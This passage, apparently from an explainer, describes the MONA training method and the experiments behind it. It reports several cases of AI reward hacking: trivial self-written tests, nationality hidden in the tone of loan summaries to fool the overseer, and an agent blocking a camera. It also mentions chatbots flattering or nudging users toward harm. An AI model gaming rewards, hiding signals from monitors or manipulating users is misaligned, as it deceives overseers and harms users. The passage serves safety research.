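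- **Programming.** A language model wrote tests for a programming task and then code that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by poor code. The MONA model had a lower recorded reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- **Loans.** A model rewrote loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would raise the reward. With ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality.
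- **Boxes.** A program had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw this happen. With a long planning horizon, the program blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

The overseer's approval must not depend on what actually happens afterwards. In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model, and the encoding returned. The model being trained had learned to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality.

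Agents trained with MONA also give up good plans that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they expect developers to be able to detect and fix those systems' exploits. MONA doesn't prevent single-step exploits, such as flattering a user within one reply.

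For a chatbot, MONA would therefore address only some of the behaviour described earlier. When Williams and colleagues' chatbot nudged undecided users towards harmful acts, the reward came from those users' later ratings, and under MONA the nudge would get no credit for them. But GPT-4o's flattery and the farewells of Meta's chatbot could please users immediately, so MONA would leave the incentive for both in place. To use MONA on logged conversations, a company would need an overseer to judge each reply by its likely consequences, without seeing how the conversation continued.

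A recommender that learns only from immediate clicks is already short-sighted, so it would need only the approval added. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tests five ways of producing approval in the box task. It describes producing approval as the main difficulty for recommenders, because the approval must capture "genuine user value" and not engagement. In its experiments, programs trained on learned approval didn't optimise enough. The paper leaves open whether longer training, on the scale of the original study's roughly one million steps, would improve their performance or bring back reward hacking.

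If a site produced the approval by predicting from its logs which articles make readers come back next month, approval would again depend on outcomes. If sensational articles bring readers back by habituating them, the recommender would receive approval for showing those articles, even though it maximised only one step at a time.
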